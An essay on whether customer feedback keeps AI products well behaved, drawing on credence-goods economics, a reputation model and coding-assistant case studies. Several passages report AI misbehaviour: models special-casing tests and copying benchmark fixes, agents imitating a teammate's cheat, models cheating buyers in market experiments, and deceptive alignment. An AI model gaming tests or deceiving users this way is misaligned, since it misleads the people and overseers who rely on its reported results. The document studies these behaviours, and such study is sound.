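# How well market feedback disciplines AI products, compared across domains of use

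## What would it take for customers to keep an AI product well behaved?

Market discipline is the pressure on a company to behave well because bad conduct would lose it customers, revenue or reputation. A restaurant owner, for example, keeps the kitchen clean partly because serving spoiled fish would drive away regulars. People who study AI risk disagree about whether the same pressure will make AI products such as chatbots and coding assistants safe. Their dispute is part of a wider one about alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend, even when the systems become too capable for people to check their work. Companies will fund much of the necessary research if they have to solve alignment before anyone will buy their products, but if customers pay only for the good behavior they can see, the rest of the work will need other funding.

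Several parties can stand between a model and the person who relies on it. A vendor, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the model and sells access to it. A deployer offers a vendor's model to its own customers or connects it to its own systems, as an airline does when it runs a support chatbot. A passenger who uses that chatbot pays the airline for a flight but doesn't pay the vendor.

### The commercial argument

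Optimists reason in four steps:

1. Buyers want AI that does what they intend.
2. When a product misbehaves, buyers notice, and they leave, complain or pay less.
3. Misbehaviour therefore costs the vendor money.
4. A vendor that wants to profit from powerful AI must therefore solve alignment.

Some work that makes AI better behaved has also made it easier to sell. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards answers that score well. The method is expensive, but it turned raw language models, which would suggest harmful acts as readily as harmless ones, into something a bank could put on its website. Optimists call such work an "alignment windfall", meaning spending that a company expects both to help align later, more powerful systems and to raise its own profits within about a year. An "alignment tax" is safety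 work that the company expects to lose money on over the same period. The research assistant Elicit fits the description of a windfall. Its users stake their reputations on the claims they take from it, so its makers split research tasks into steps that users can inspect, and that openness is a large part of what they sell.

A more ambitious version of the argument holds that a company that builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) will be unable to launch it because the company can't show that it is safe. That may well be right, but in this version journalists, regulators, security officials and nervous directors prevent the launch, and customers play almost no part. Evidence that society won't tolerate unsafe AI is not evidence that customers would refuse to buy it.

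*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formalises the argument for everyday errors. It models one vendor that serves several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each such accident costs the agency money, through a lost reputation or a regulator's penalty. In the model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The vendor may spend too little, because the agencies do not pay it the full value of a safer AI model. The paper leaves out catastrophes. It also assumes the point most in dispute, that every accident costs the deployer money, and so does not cover accidents that nobody notices.

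Prices could restrain AI even if customers did not. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, modelled an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents, and the agents divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing evaluations without doing the work. Diversion reduces the demand for labour and so lowers wages, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin. An agent that puts some weight on its firm's profit then diverts less. A shared risk of large losses weakens this effect. Because nobody in the model catches an agent cheating and switches to another supplier, the result does not support the claim that buyers keep AI well behaved.

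### What buyers do not notice

Critics reply that a vendor earns money only by fixing the safety problems its customers notice, because a system sells if it appears to do what users want. They generally expect vendors to fix a chatbot that insults people, since customers can see the fault. They worry about systems that appear to behave well but don't. A model might act well in every ordinary exchange because good conduct keeps it in use, and act otherwise once it could gain by doing so. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and a customer would not see it in daily use. Training that removes visible misconduct could even make it harder to find. Buyers may also notice a fault and stay, if the model that sometimes lies is also the most capable one on sale.

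Optimists argue that self-interest gives buyers a reason to be cautious, because a misaligned AI may steal from them, whereas someone who pays extra for an ethically made shirt gets much the same shirt. They add that buyers who cannot judge a safety claim can defer to a government institute that can. This argument has some force, but the institute then has to detect the problems instead of the buyer.

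*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure easily over short periods, such as persuading someone, but less well for goals such as helping them find out what is true. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies against whatever measure people give it. Companies would go on delivering value to consumers "as measured by profit", but profit would gradually become a worse measure of that value, until it came mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. People would notice and improve the measures for a time, but the fixes would eventually become too complicated for them to judge. Christiano also describes a more abrupt danger, that some systems might seek influence and perform well in training because doing so helps them gain it. People might then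 catch every small failure and still get no medium-sized warning before a large one.

That describes what happens if alignment goes unsolved. In comments under the essay, Christiano said his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Of the failures that do occur, he expected people typically to fix "the most overt" ones. Carl Shulman replied that a world with such partial fixes would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like click-maximisation on Facebook.

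Evidence that vendors repair the faults customers complain about does not help decide between the optimists and Christiano. The optimists predict such repairs, and Christiano also predicts them for a world on its way to disaster. The informative cases are therefore the faults that customers do not easily see.

The first premise of the commercial argument also needs qualifying, because a buyer may want something that is bad for the user. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) reports tests of eight leading models whose instructions contained a deployer's commercial objectives. Six of them failed severely in 17 to 41 per cent of scenarios, for example by inventing safety information or dismissing serious health risks. Claude Opus 4.5 had no severe failures, so a vendor can train a model to withstand this pressure. But a deployer interested only in sales might have had little reason to complain about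 the six that failed.

### Three kinds of goods

Economists sort products by when a buyer can learn their quality. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying. Wine is an experience good because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. A buyer cannot judge a credence good even after using it. For example, a driver whose car runs again does not know whether the mechanic needed to replace the part. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) mentions a Department of Transportation survey's estimate that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

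The same chatbot can fall into all of these categories, depending on the request. A user who asks it to shorten an email can judge the result by reading it, and one who asks for a recipe can judge it after cooking the dish. A user who asks whether a lease clause is enforceable may never learn whether the answer was right.

To see what protects buyers of credence goods, Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment and did not know which. The seller found out, chose a treatment and chose what to charge. The researchers switched four protections on and off, in all sixteen combinations:

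- Liability obliged sellers to supply a treatment that solved the problem.
- Verifiability obliged them to charge for what they had supplied.
- Reputation let buyers recognise a seller they had met before.
- Competition let buyers choose among sellers.

Liability had a large effect, verifiability had a minor effect at most, and reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, it did not make the market more efficient because sellers so often supplied inadequate treatment.

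Reputation worked better in laboratory markets for experience goods. Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, whose work Dulleck and colleagues discuss, found that these markets were more efficient when sellers could build a reputation, and more efficient still when sellers also competed. Together, the experiments suggest that customers can discipline a wine merchant but will struggle to discipline a mechanic. The credence-goods experiment is limited because its buyers knew only their own history with a seller, while buyers of AI also read reviews and news. That may matter less than it seems, because showing buyers every seller's full record made no difference in the experience-goods markets.

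*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports a later, similar experiment in which language models acted as both buyers and experts. Without liability, no transaction between models succeeded, whatever objective the researchers gave them, though human participants did better under the same condition. However, these were one-off encounters, and a vendor with monthly subscribers has more to lose.

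### Learning from feedback

Even a buyer who sees outcomes can learn the wrong lesson from them. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues, predicted the disease and was always right, because his own hands were spreading it. Hogarth had earlier coined the term "wicked" for learning environments like this one, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and links each outcome to the judgment that led to it.

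Much of the problem is missing feedback. An employer who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the rejected ones would have performed, so the employer can't learn whether the test works. Similarly, people who ask a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects decide how much to trust it based on the errors they caught, without knowing how many they missed. Hogarth and colleagues also describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after one bad result and so never correct their impression of it. A vendor that fixes a fault may therefore win back few of the customers who left over it, which gives the vendor less reason to fix it.

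Daniel Kahneman, a sceptic about expert intuition, and Gary Klein, an admirer of it, agreed in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the soundness of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Learning them takes long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Firefighters and nurses often get that kind of practice, while people who pick stocks do not but can feel just as sure of themselves. A user's confidence in an AI product is therefore weak evidence that the product is good. Even quick feedback does little to help users judge a product if the model's errors follow no pattern they could learn to recognise.

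### Five conditions for buyer feedback

These findings suggest five conditions under which customers can restrain a vendor.

Fast verifiable feedback means that buyers soon learn whether the output was good, without relying on the product's own assurance. The main obstacle is the latent defect, a fault that does not show when the buyer accepts the output and causes harm later. Attributability is how easily someone can trace a failure to the AI product that caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links both conditions to market failure: private companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace".

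When customers buy repeatedly, a vendor with a bad product risks losing future sales. That risk disciplines the vendor only if customers can use what they learned from one purchase in making the next. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a market where they can't. Consumers discover a system's quality after using it, but there are so many sellers, all charging the same price and with the bad ones imitating the good, that this experience doesn't help them choose the next system.

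Bounded damage means that a single failure is small enough for people to survive it, pay for it and learn from it. Trial and error works poorly when the first error is fatal. A vendor also cannot lose more than it owns, so once a failure is large enough to bankrupt it, further harm to others does not increase its loss.

Competent evaluators are people who can tell good output from bad and can act on that judgment. Customers can fare worse without them. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Competence is also narrower than a job title implies. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be skilled with figures such as accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with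 or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can also distort customer feedback, since the people it misleads may rate the product highly.

| Condition | Strong | Partial | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast verifiable feedback | Buyers can confirm most failures within hours or days | Failures take weeks or months to appear, or only some kinds appear | Most failures appear years later or never |
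| Attributability | Records tie the failure to one product's output | Tracing takes an investigation, or the user or deployer shares the blame | Many other causes could explain the harm |
| Repeat use | Buyers return often and can switch cheaply | Buyers return but switching is costly, or they buy rarely and rely on others' reviews | Buyers purchase once, or cannot leave |
| Bounded damage | The buyer can undo the failure or absorb its cost | The loss is serious, but money can repair most of it | The harm is irreversible or exceeds what the vendor could pay |
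| Competent evaluators | Those who judge the output are able to, and they influence the purchase | Able judges see only a sample, or have little say in the purchase | Users lack the knowledge to judge, or prefer output that harms them |

The ratings involve judgment, and one product can earn different ratings for different failures. For example, buyers notice right away when a program crashes, but a security hole may stay hidden for years. Averaging the five ratings would be a mistake, because a high one does not always make up for a low one. Having customers return every day does not help if nobody can tell that an answer was wrong. Some strengths can make up for weaknesses, as when reviews stand in for a buyer's own experience.

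### Buyer feedback and outside channels

Buyer feedback is market discipline through customers who stay, leave, complain or pay less. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, discuss the loss of future business as a sanction that firms use on one another without going to court. Outside channels are courts, regulators, insurers, journalists and independent testers that detect or punish failures buyers miss.

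In practice the two mix. Suppose a newspaper reveals that a chatbot has been giving dangerous answers, subscribers cancel, and the vendor retrains the model. The cancellations cost the vendor money, but a reporter found the fault, and without the report sales would probably have held up. It helps to ask separately who detected a failure and who penalized the vendor for it. Anyone who credits just "the market" will expect the same improvement where no reporter is investigating. A government could make a more serious mistake by relaxing liability law because competition seemed to be working, when competition was working because of liability. In the credence-goods experiment, sellers with plenty of competition kept supplying inadequate treatment until a rule prevented it.

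Some outside channels improve buyer feedback. They give buyers information that someone else has produced but leave the choice to them. *When Life Gives You AI* finds that even a simple badge can reduce the adoption of harmful systems, provided that low-accuracy labels reliably mark the bad ones. Other channels bypass the customer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require the developers of the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers would enforce minimum safety measures. Insurers compete and charge premiums, but this scheme would exist only because the law required developers to buy insurance, and it would work the same way even if no user ever noticed a fault.

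## When does careful conduct pay better than cutting corners?

A vendor that skimps on safety testing saves money now but may lose customers later. The economists Klein and Leffler worked out when such a saving is worth the risk, long before AI products were sold. They imagined a market without courts, where a cheated buyer can only stop buying. A firm there might sell appliances whose motors should run quietly, though buyers can't check this in the shop. It can fit good motors, or fit the cheapest ones and charge the same price until buyers find out. It stays honest only if the profits it expects from future sales, discounted to today's money, exceed what it would gain by cheating once.

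Future sales give a firm a reason to stay honest only if it profits from them. In Klein and Leffler's model, ordinary competition pushes prices down to cost, and at that price every firm cheats, even though all customers hear about the fraud at once and switch to other sellers. Buyers who want good quality must therefore pay more than it costs to produce. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" and trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals.

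Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that good products must sell above cost, or sellers would lower the quality before buyers noticed. In his model, the premium also repays sellers for what they invested in building a reputation.

### A simple version

Suppose a vendor sells subscriptions to an AI product. Four numbers describe its dealings with each customer:

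- *m* is the profit it makes per period when it is careful.
- *c* is the extra amount it saves per period by being careless.
- *d* is the value today of a dollar of profit next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower if the customer is likely to leave anyway.
- *q* is the probability that a careless period costs the vendor that customer.

Assume that a careful vendor never fails. Its customer is then worth *m* + *dm* + *d*²*m* and so on, which adds up to *m*/(1 − *d*). One careless period brings in an extra *c* but puts at risk everything the customer would have paid from the next period onwards, worth *dm*/(1 − *d*) today. The vendor loses that sum with probability *q*, so care pays if

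*q* × *dm*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *c*

which rearranges to

*q* ≥ *c*(1 − *d*)/(*md*)

A vendor that plans to be careless forever faces the same threshold. The threshold for *q* rises as the profit margin *m* shrinks, and when *m* is almost zero, no realistic *q* is high enough. A price war between AI vendors would therefore weaken their reason to be careful, unless carelessness also became less tempting.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), Shapiro's working version of the paper, states the same relationship differently. The premium must equal the saving from low quality, multiplied by the interest rate and divided by the probability that buyers observe the true quality. If they observe it only one time in ten, the premium must be ten times as large as if they always did. Shapiro also shows that a legal minimum standard can help reputation work. Sellers save less by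 cutting quality when the law forbids the worst products, so a smaller premium keeps them honest.

### From a failure to a lost customer

For a vendor to lose a customer through carelessness, the carelessness must cause a failure, and the customer must notice the failure, trace it to the product and leave because of it. Multiplying the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, gives *q*.

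The numbers below are invented. The vendor makes 10 dollars a period from each customer and saves 2 dollars by being careless. Its *d* is 0.95 in every row except the last, where it is 0.2.

| Invented case | Failure | Noticed | Traced | Acted on | *q* | Threshold | Does care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible faults | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.0105 | Yes |
| Hidden faults | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 0.0105 | No |
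| Visible faults, customers unlikely to return | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.8 | No |

A careless vendor saves 2 dollars. It can expect to lose about 5 dollars in future profit if faults are visible, but only about 30 cents if they are hidden. The product fails equally often in both cases, and customers who know what happened are equally willing to leave. Most of the difference comes from the chance of noticing a fault. If only the chance of tracing a fault fell to 0.5, *q* would be 0.015 and care would still pay. If only the chance of noticing one fell to 0.05, *q* would be 0.0027 and care would not pay.

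When customers are unlikely to return, better information can't make careful conduct pay better than cutting corners. The threshold for *q* is 0.8, but carelessness causes a failure in only a fifth of periods, so *q* could not exceed 0.2 even if customers caught and punished every failure. Rare disasters face a similar limit. If carelessness causes a failure once in a thousand periods, the risk of losing the affected customer is at most 0.001, which is too small to matter to this vendor however terrible the failure is.

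Delay also raises the threshold. If each period is a month and a fault takes two years to come to light, the threshold rises from 0.0105 to about 0.034, because the vendor keeps the customer's payments in the meantime and discounts the eventual loss. Care is then no longer profitable, even for visible faults. A guarantee covers only part of such a delay. Shapiro gives the example of a washing machine with a one-year guarantee that the buyer expects to last ten years.

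Optimists can reasonably reply that customers warn each other about hidden faults. The calculation assumes that the vendor loses one customer per discovery. If the person who found the fault posted a warning and eight customers left, the expected loss would be eight times as large and care would pay again. A large vendor has many customers who might find the fault, and a newspaper report could drive away far more than eight. Klein and Leffler go further and assume that everyone leaves. They acknowledge that the premium must be higher when news travels imperfectly, when customers forget, or when new customers keep arriving who never heard the news. Warnings only multiply the effect of a discovery, so they don't help if no customer can recognise the fault.

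Customers also need to know which firm to blame. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, and each firm bears only a fraction of the cost of its own cheating. Someone who gets bad advice from a shop's chatbot may decide to avoid chatbots without learning which vendor trained the model.

Reputation can also fail if everyone knows the date a firm will close. The firm will cheat in its last period because it has no future sales to protect. Buyers who expect this will not pay extra in that period, so the firm gains nothing by behaving well in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that this collapse requires a known final date, so a premium can still keep a firm honest if buyers know only that it will close someday.

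### When careful conduct loses customers

In the model so far, customers leave only because of careless conduct. Some might also leave because a product is careful, for example if it refuses a request or tells them their business plan is poor. Let *r* be the probability that a careful period drives a customer away.

Even if carelessness saves nothing (*c* is zero), the vendor makes more money from whichever conduct loses fewer customers, so care is more profitable only when *q* exceeds *r*. For visible faults *q* is 0.027, so an *r* of 0.03 would make carelessness more profitable. When carelessness does save money, *q* has to exceed *r* by some margin. With the 2-dollar saving and an *r* of 0.03, *q* would need to be about 0.047.

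This is a worse problem for the commercial argument than hidden faults, which leave a vendor little to gain from being careful. When customers dislike careful conduct, being careful loses the vendor money. Easier switching wouldn't help, because customers would use it to leave the careful vendor. The same *r* can also stand for a careful vendor's honest mistakes, which the simple version left out. If customers can't tell honest mistakes from negligence, they punish both, and *q* and *r* move closer together.

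### When the harm exceeds what the vendor owns

Courts can make a careless vendor pay even when no customer leaves, but they can't collect more than the vendor has. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it can't pay in full what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this limit, which can apply to firms as well as individuals.

A vendor has less incentive to prevent accidents when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a vendor is worth 1 billion dollars, and 2 million dollars of careful testing would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does 10 billion dollars of harm. The testing would prevent 10 million dollars of expected harm, five times its cost. But the vendor can lose at most 1 billion dollars, so its own expected loss from skipping the tests is only 1 million dollars, half of what they cost. Raising the damages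 would not change this, and neither would angrier customers if the 1 billion already includes the value of all the vendor's future sales.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two remedies. Governments can require firms to own a minimum amount of assets before they take up a dangerous activity, or to insure themselves against the harm they might do. Both rules may shut out some firms with few assets that ought to be allowed in. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, but otherwise it weakens their incentive to take care. If insurers, like customers, can't tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, compulsory insurance would therefore tend to weaken developers' incentive to test.

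### What happened in laboratory markets

The inequality assumes that vendors calculate and that customers respond with fixed probabilities. The credence-goods experiment by Dulleck and colleagues tested how people behave when they can make money by cheating. Students traded in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds. Each buyer had an even chance of needing the expensive treatment, which cost the seller 6 points to provide, or the cheap one, which cost 2. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

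Buyers saw their earnings after every round, so those who needed the expensive treatment but got the cheap one could work out that the seller had cheated them. Those who needed only the cheap treatment couldn't tell whether the seller would have cheated them if they had needed the expensive one. So only about half of the buyers could detect a seller who always supplied the cheap treatment.

The table gives results for seven of the sixteen combinations of protections. "Gains achieved" is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers together realised.

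| Protections in force | Buyers who traded | Expensive treatments withheld | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |

Reputation attracted buyers but didn't make sellers any more likely to provide the expensive treatment. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that it may have hurt buyers by making them too trusting. Reputation did reduce overcharging, in which a seller provides the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one, from 88 to 62 per cent of the cases where that was possible. Verifiability, like an honest itemised bill, shows buyers what the seller did but not whether it was the right thing to do, and it achieved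 almost nothing alone.

The combination of verifiability, reputation and competition is the best evidence here for optimism about market feedback. Sellers withheld fewer treatments under it, and the gains were well over twice those from verifiability alone, but only a little over half those from liability.

The design made it hard for reputation to work. Everybody knew that the game would end after round 16, so standard theory predicted that reputation alone would have no effect. When sellers had both reputations and competitors, theory allowed for mostly honest trade in the first nine rounds, but the gains in that condition were still only 14 per cent.

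Buyers responded to the cheating they noticed. In markets without liability, reputation or competition, 57 per cent traded again in the round after a satisfactory treatment, compared with 32 per cent after being cheated. Because they couldn't identify the seller who had cheated them, they avoided honest sellers too, which is the problem Klein and Leffler described. Even with no protections in force, 27 per cent of sellers gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

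The liability result shows what a perfect rule could do, because the software prevented sellers from withholding a treatment that a buyer needed. A real court acts after the event, and only if someone sues and can prove the case. Dulleck and colleagues observe that a court may be unable to measure whether a medical treatment worked, for instance when the complaint is pain, and that the outcome may depend on what the patient did. Liability also raised the average price buyers paid from about 7.1 to 7.8 points, though they were still much better off overall.

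Liability does not prevent every kind of cheating either. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a study in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. A rule that sellers must solve the customer's problem doesn't stop them from treating problems that don't exist. It can even encourage overtreatment, because a professional who is unsure of a diagnosis and afraid of a lawsuit has a reason to do too much. For the same reason, an AI vendor might make its chatbot refer everyone to a doctor.

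For AI advice, the experiment suggests that a guaranteed outcome can replace missing feedback, but a record of what the product did is much less useful to a buyer who can't judge it. Many AI users get less feedback than these students, who learned right away whether their problem was solved. Reviews might provide some of the missing feedback. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* cites a field experiment on repair services in which online ratings improved results for customers, but the chance to diagnose the fault themselves did not.

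### Language models as sellers and buyers

The main experiments in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* put an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, into the same kind of market for a single round. In one, people bought from models instructed to earn as much as possible for the seller. With no protections, between 44 and 50 per cent of buyers approached an AI seller, compared with 66 per cent for a human seller. Their suspicion was justified, because the models always supplied the cheap treatment. Under liability, about 78 per cent of buyers approached the seller, whether the seller was an AI or a human. By staying away, people partly made up for the missing feedback, but they also gave up the benefits of good advice.

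Another experiment tested whether buyers could use information about a seller's intentions instead. Human sellers could let the model decide for them and choose its goal, such as maximising their own earnings or the joint earnings of buyer and seller. When buyers could see the goal, the market without protections produced 74 per cent of the maximum possible income, compared with 52 per cent when they could not. The share of buyers who chose a model with a selfish goal fell from 53 to 11 per cent, and the share who chose one that maximised joint earnings rose from 20 to 58 per cent.

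So competition can reward good conduct before anyone has observed a result, if buyers know the product's goal. But the researchers guaranteed that each disclosed goal was the model's actual instruction, and ordinary customers have no such guarantee from a vendor. Customers would also need to know that the model follows its instructions when nobody is checking, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to establish. Somebody competent would have to verify both the instructions and whether the model follows them.

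People might also leave the judging to AI agents that shop for them. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. When markets had no protections and sellers were told to maximise their own earnings, buyers stayed away until prices fell, and almost all of them were trading by the fourth round. The sellers planned to withhold nearly every expensive treatment throughout the game, but the buyers looked mainly at prices and kept returning.

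Letting these buyers recognise individual sellers reduced the buyers' earnings. Each group of four buyers earned a total of 55 dollars over the game, compared with 160 when sellers were anonymous. They would have earned about 102 by not trading at all. When the sellers had no stated goal, reputation instead raised buyers' earnings from 103 to 184 dollars, although the sellers still withheld 87 per cent of expensive treatments.

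The sellers' instructions mattered far more than anything the buyers did. In the same markets, sellers told to be fair or to maximise joint earnings withheld at most about 6 per cent of expensive treatments. But those told to maximise joint earnings set their prices so low that they lost money, which a company could not do for long. A developer can evidently make a model honest in this setting, but these buyers gave the developer no commercial reason to do so.

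In terms of the inequality, the AI buyers' chance of acting on a failure was very low, even when they could see the loss in their own earnings and knew which seller had caused it. They had only their own trading histories to learn from, and a newer model, or one told to avoid sellers who had cheated before, might do better. An agent that shops mainly on price would squeeze vendors' margins further and make carelessness more tempting.

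## Do buyers of coding assistants notice bad code?

Coding assistants write and change software on request. Early ones completed the line a programmer was typing. Current ones work as agents. A programmer describes a bug, and the agent edits the project's files, runs the program and submits a pull request, a proposed change that somebody can inspect before merging it. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and Devin all work this way.

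If customers can discipline any AI product, they should be able to discipline coding assistants. Bad code is often easy to notice because the program crashes or produces nonsense. Programmers also write tests, which run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers, usually within seconds. Version-control software logs each change with its date and author, so a team can trace a fault to the pull request that introduced it and undo that change. Many users write code for a living and work with the product every day. Switching is also easy, since the code is in ordinary files that a rival's assistant can edit just as well.

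The authorship records are good but imperfect. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) audited 325 pull requests labelled as an agent's work. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67 per cent of them and shared the work with a human in 22 per cent. In 6 per cent, a human had made all the substantive changes. Changes also cannot always be undone, because an agent connected to live systems can delete data that version history cannot restore.

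### Complaints that worked

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes the company had made to the product.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
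| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its own tests suggested that users would get slightly worse results much faster. Users complained until the company reversed the change.

The bug came from an attempt to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break. The software should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but it cleared it again at every later step, so the model continued without a record of why it had chosen its current course. Users found the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The third change limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of testing, but when it ran a broader set of tests after the complaints, one showed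 a 3 per cent drop.

The bug is the best evidence here for optimism about market feedback. It had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff, but customers noticed the symptoms. Anthropic says the people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible, and it reset every subscriber's usage limits. Buyer feedback achieved this without a court or regulator, and complaints were apparently enough, since Anthropic mentions no wave of cancellations.

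It was not especially quick, though. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual complaints, partly because the changes affected different users at different times. Most users also kept the lower effort setting even after the company made the setting easier to see and change.

More importantly, these faults made the product look worse. Customers wanted a better assistant and the vendor wanted to sell them one, so they agreed on what to fix. Faults that make a product look better than it is are a harder test of market feedback.

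### When the assistant games the test

Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a fault of this kind. It sometimes special-cased tests, writing code that produced the answers needed to pass them instead of solving the general problem. If a test checks that a function converts 20 degrees Celsius to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, a special-cased function returns 68 whenever it receives 20 and is useless for any other temperature. Special-casing is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task.

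A programmer who reads a function written only to pass its tests sees the trick at once, but one who looks only at the test results doesn't find out until the program receives an input that the tests didn't cover.

Anthropic reported that the next generation, Claude 4, special-cased tests less often. Its *System Card* (2025) has a chapter on reward hacking that analyses behaviour in Claude Code in detail and gives advice on how to word prompts. The reduction is roughly consistent with the commercial argument, because code that works only in the tests annoys the people who pay for it. But the evidence for it comes largely from Anthropic's own measurements, which can be wrong. In September 2025, four months after publishing the system card, Anthropic corrected its figures for one of the coding evaluations, an error that customers could hardly have spotted by using the product.

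Later models still cheat when circumstances encourage it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too. Rejection was a weak deterrent, as 34 per cent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The experiments were designed to study cheating, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The results suggest that a team that catches one agent cheating should hide the cheat from the other agents.

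Test scores also influence which assistant people buy. Public benchmarks often consist of old bugs from open-source projects, and the fixes are still online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding assistant and trains its own model, Composer. The auditors examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. In 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out.

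Cursor then cut off the models' access to the project history and most of the internet. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. A buyer who compared the two Claude models by their published scores would therefore have overestimated how much better the newer one was at fixing bugs. Cursor has a commercial interest here because it promotes its own benchmark, but it published the result even though its own model's score fell more than its competitor's. Competition can help buyers who can't check scores themselves when rivals check each other's.

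### Faults that pass the tests

Even when code passes its tests without gaming them, the tests check only the cases somebody thought of, and they don't measure whether the next programmer will be able to understand the code.

An experiment published in March 2026 measured how far test results and expert judgment differ. Researchers asked four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, whether they would merge AI-written fixes for bugs in their projects. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of real bugs. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

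The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. Expert reviewers are evidently fussy or inconsistent, so the researchers scored the AI models relative to that rate, and a model with 34 per cent of its fixes accepted would score 50. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores for the models averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated test scores, compared with about 35 points before it. The maintainers judged that roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

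Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug.

The experiment is a limited guide to today's products. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old. The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, came from only three projects, and may have recognised some of the old human fixes.

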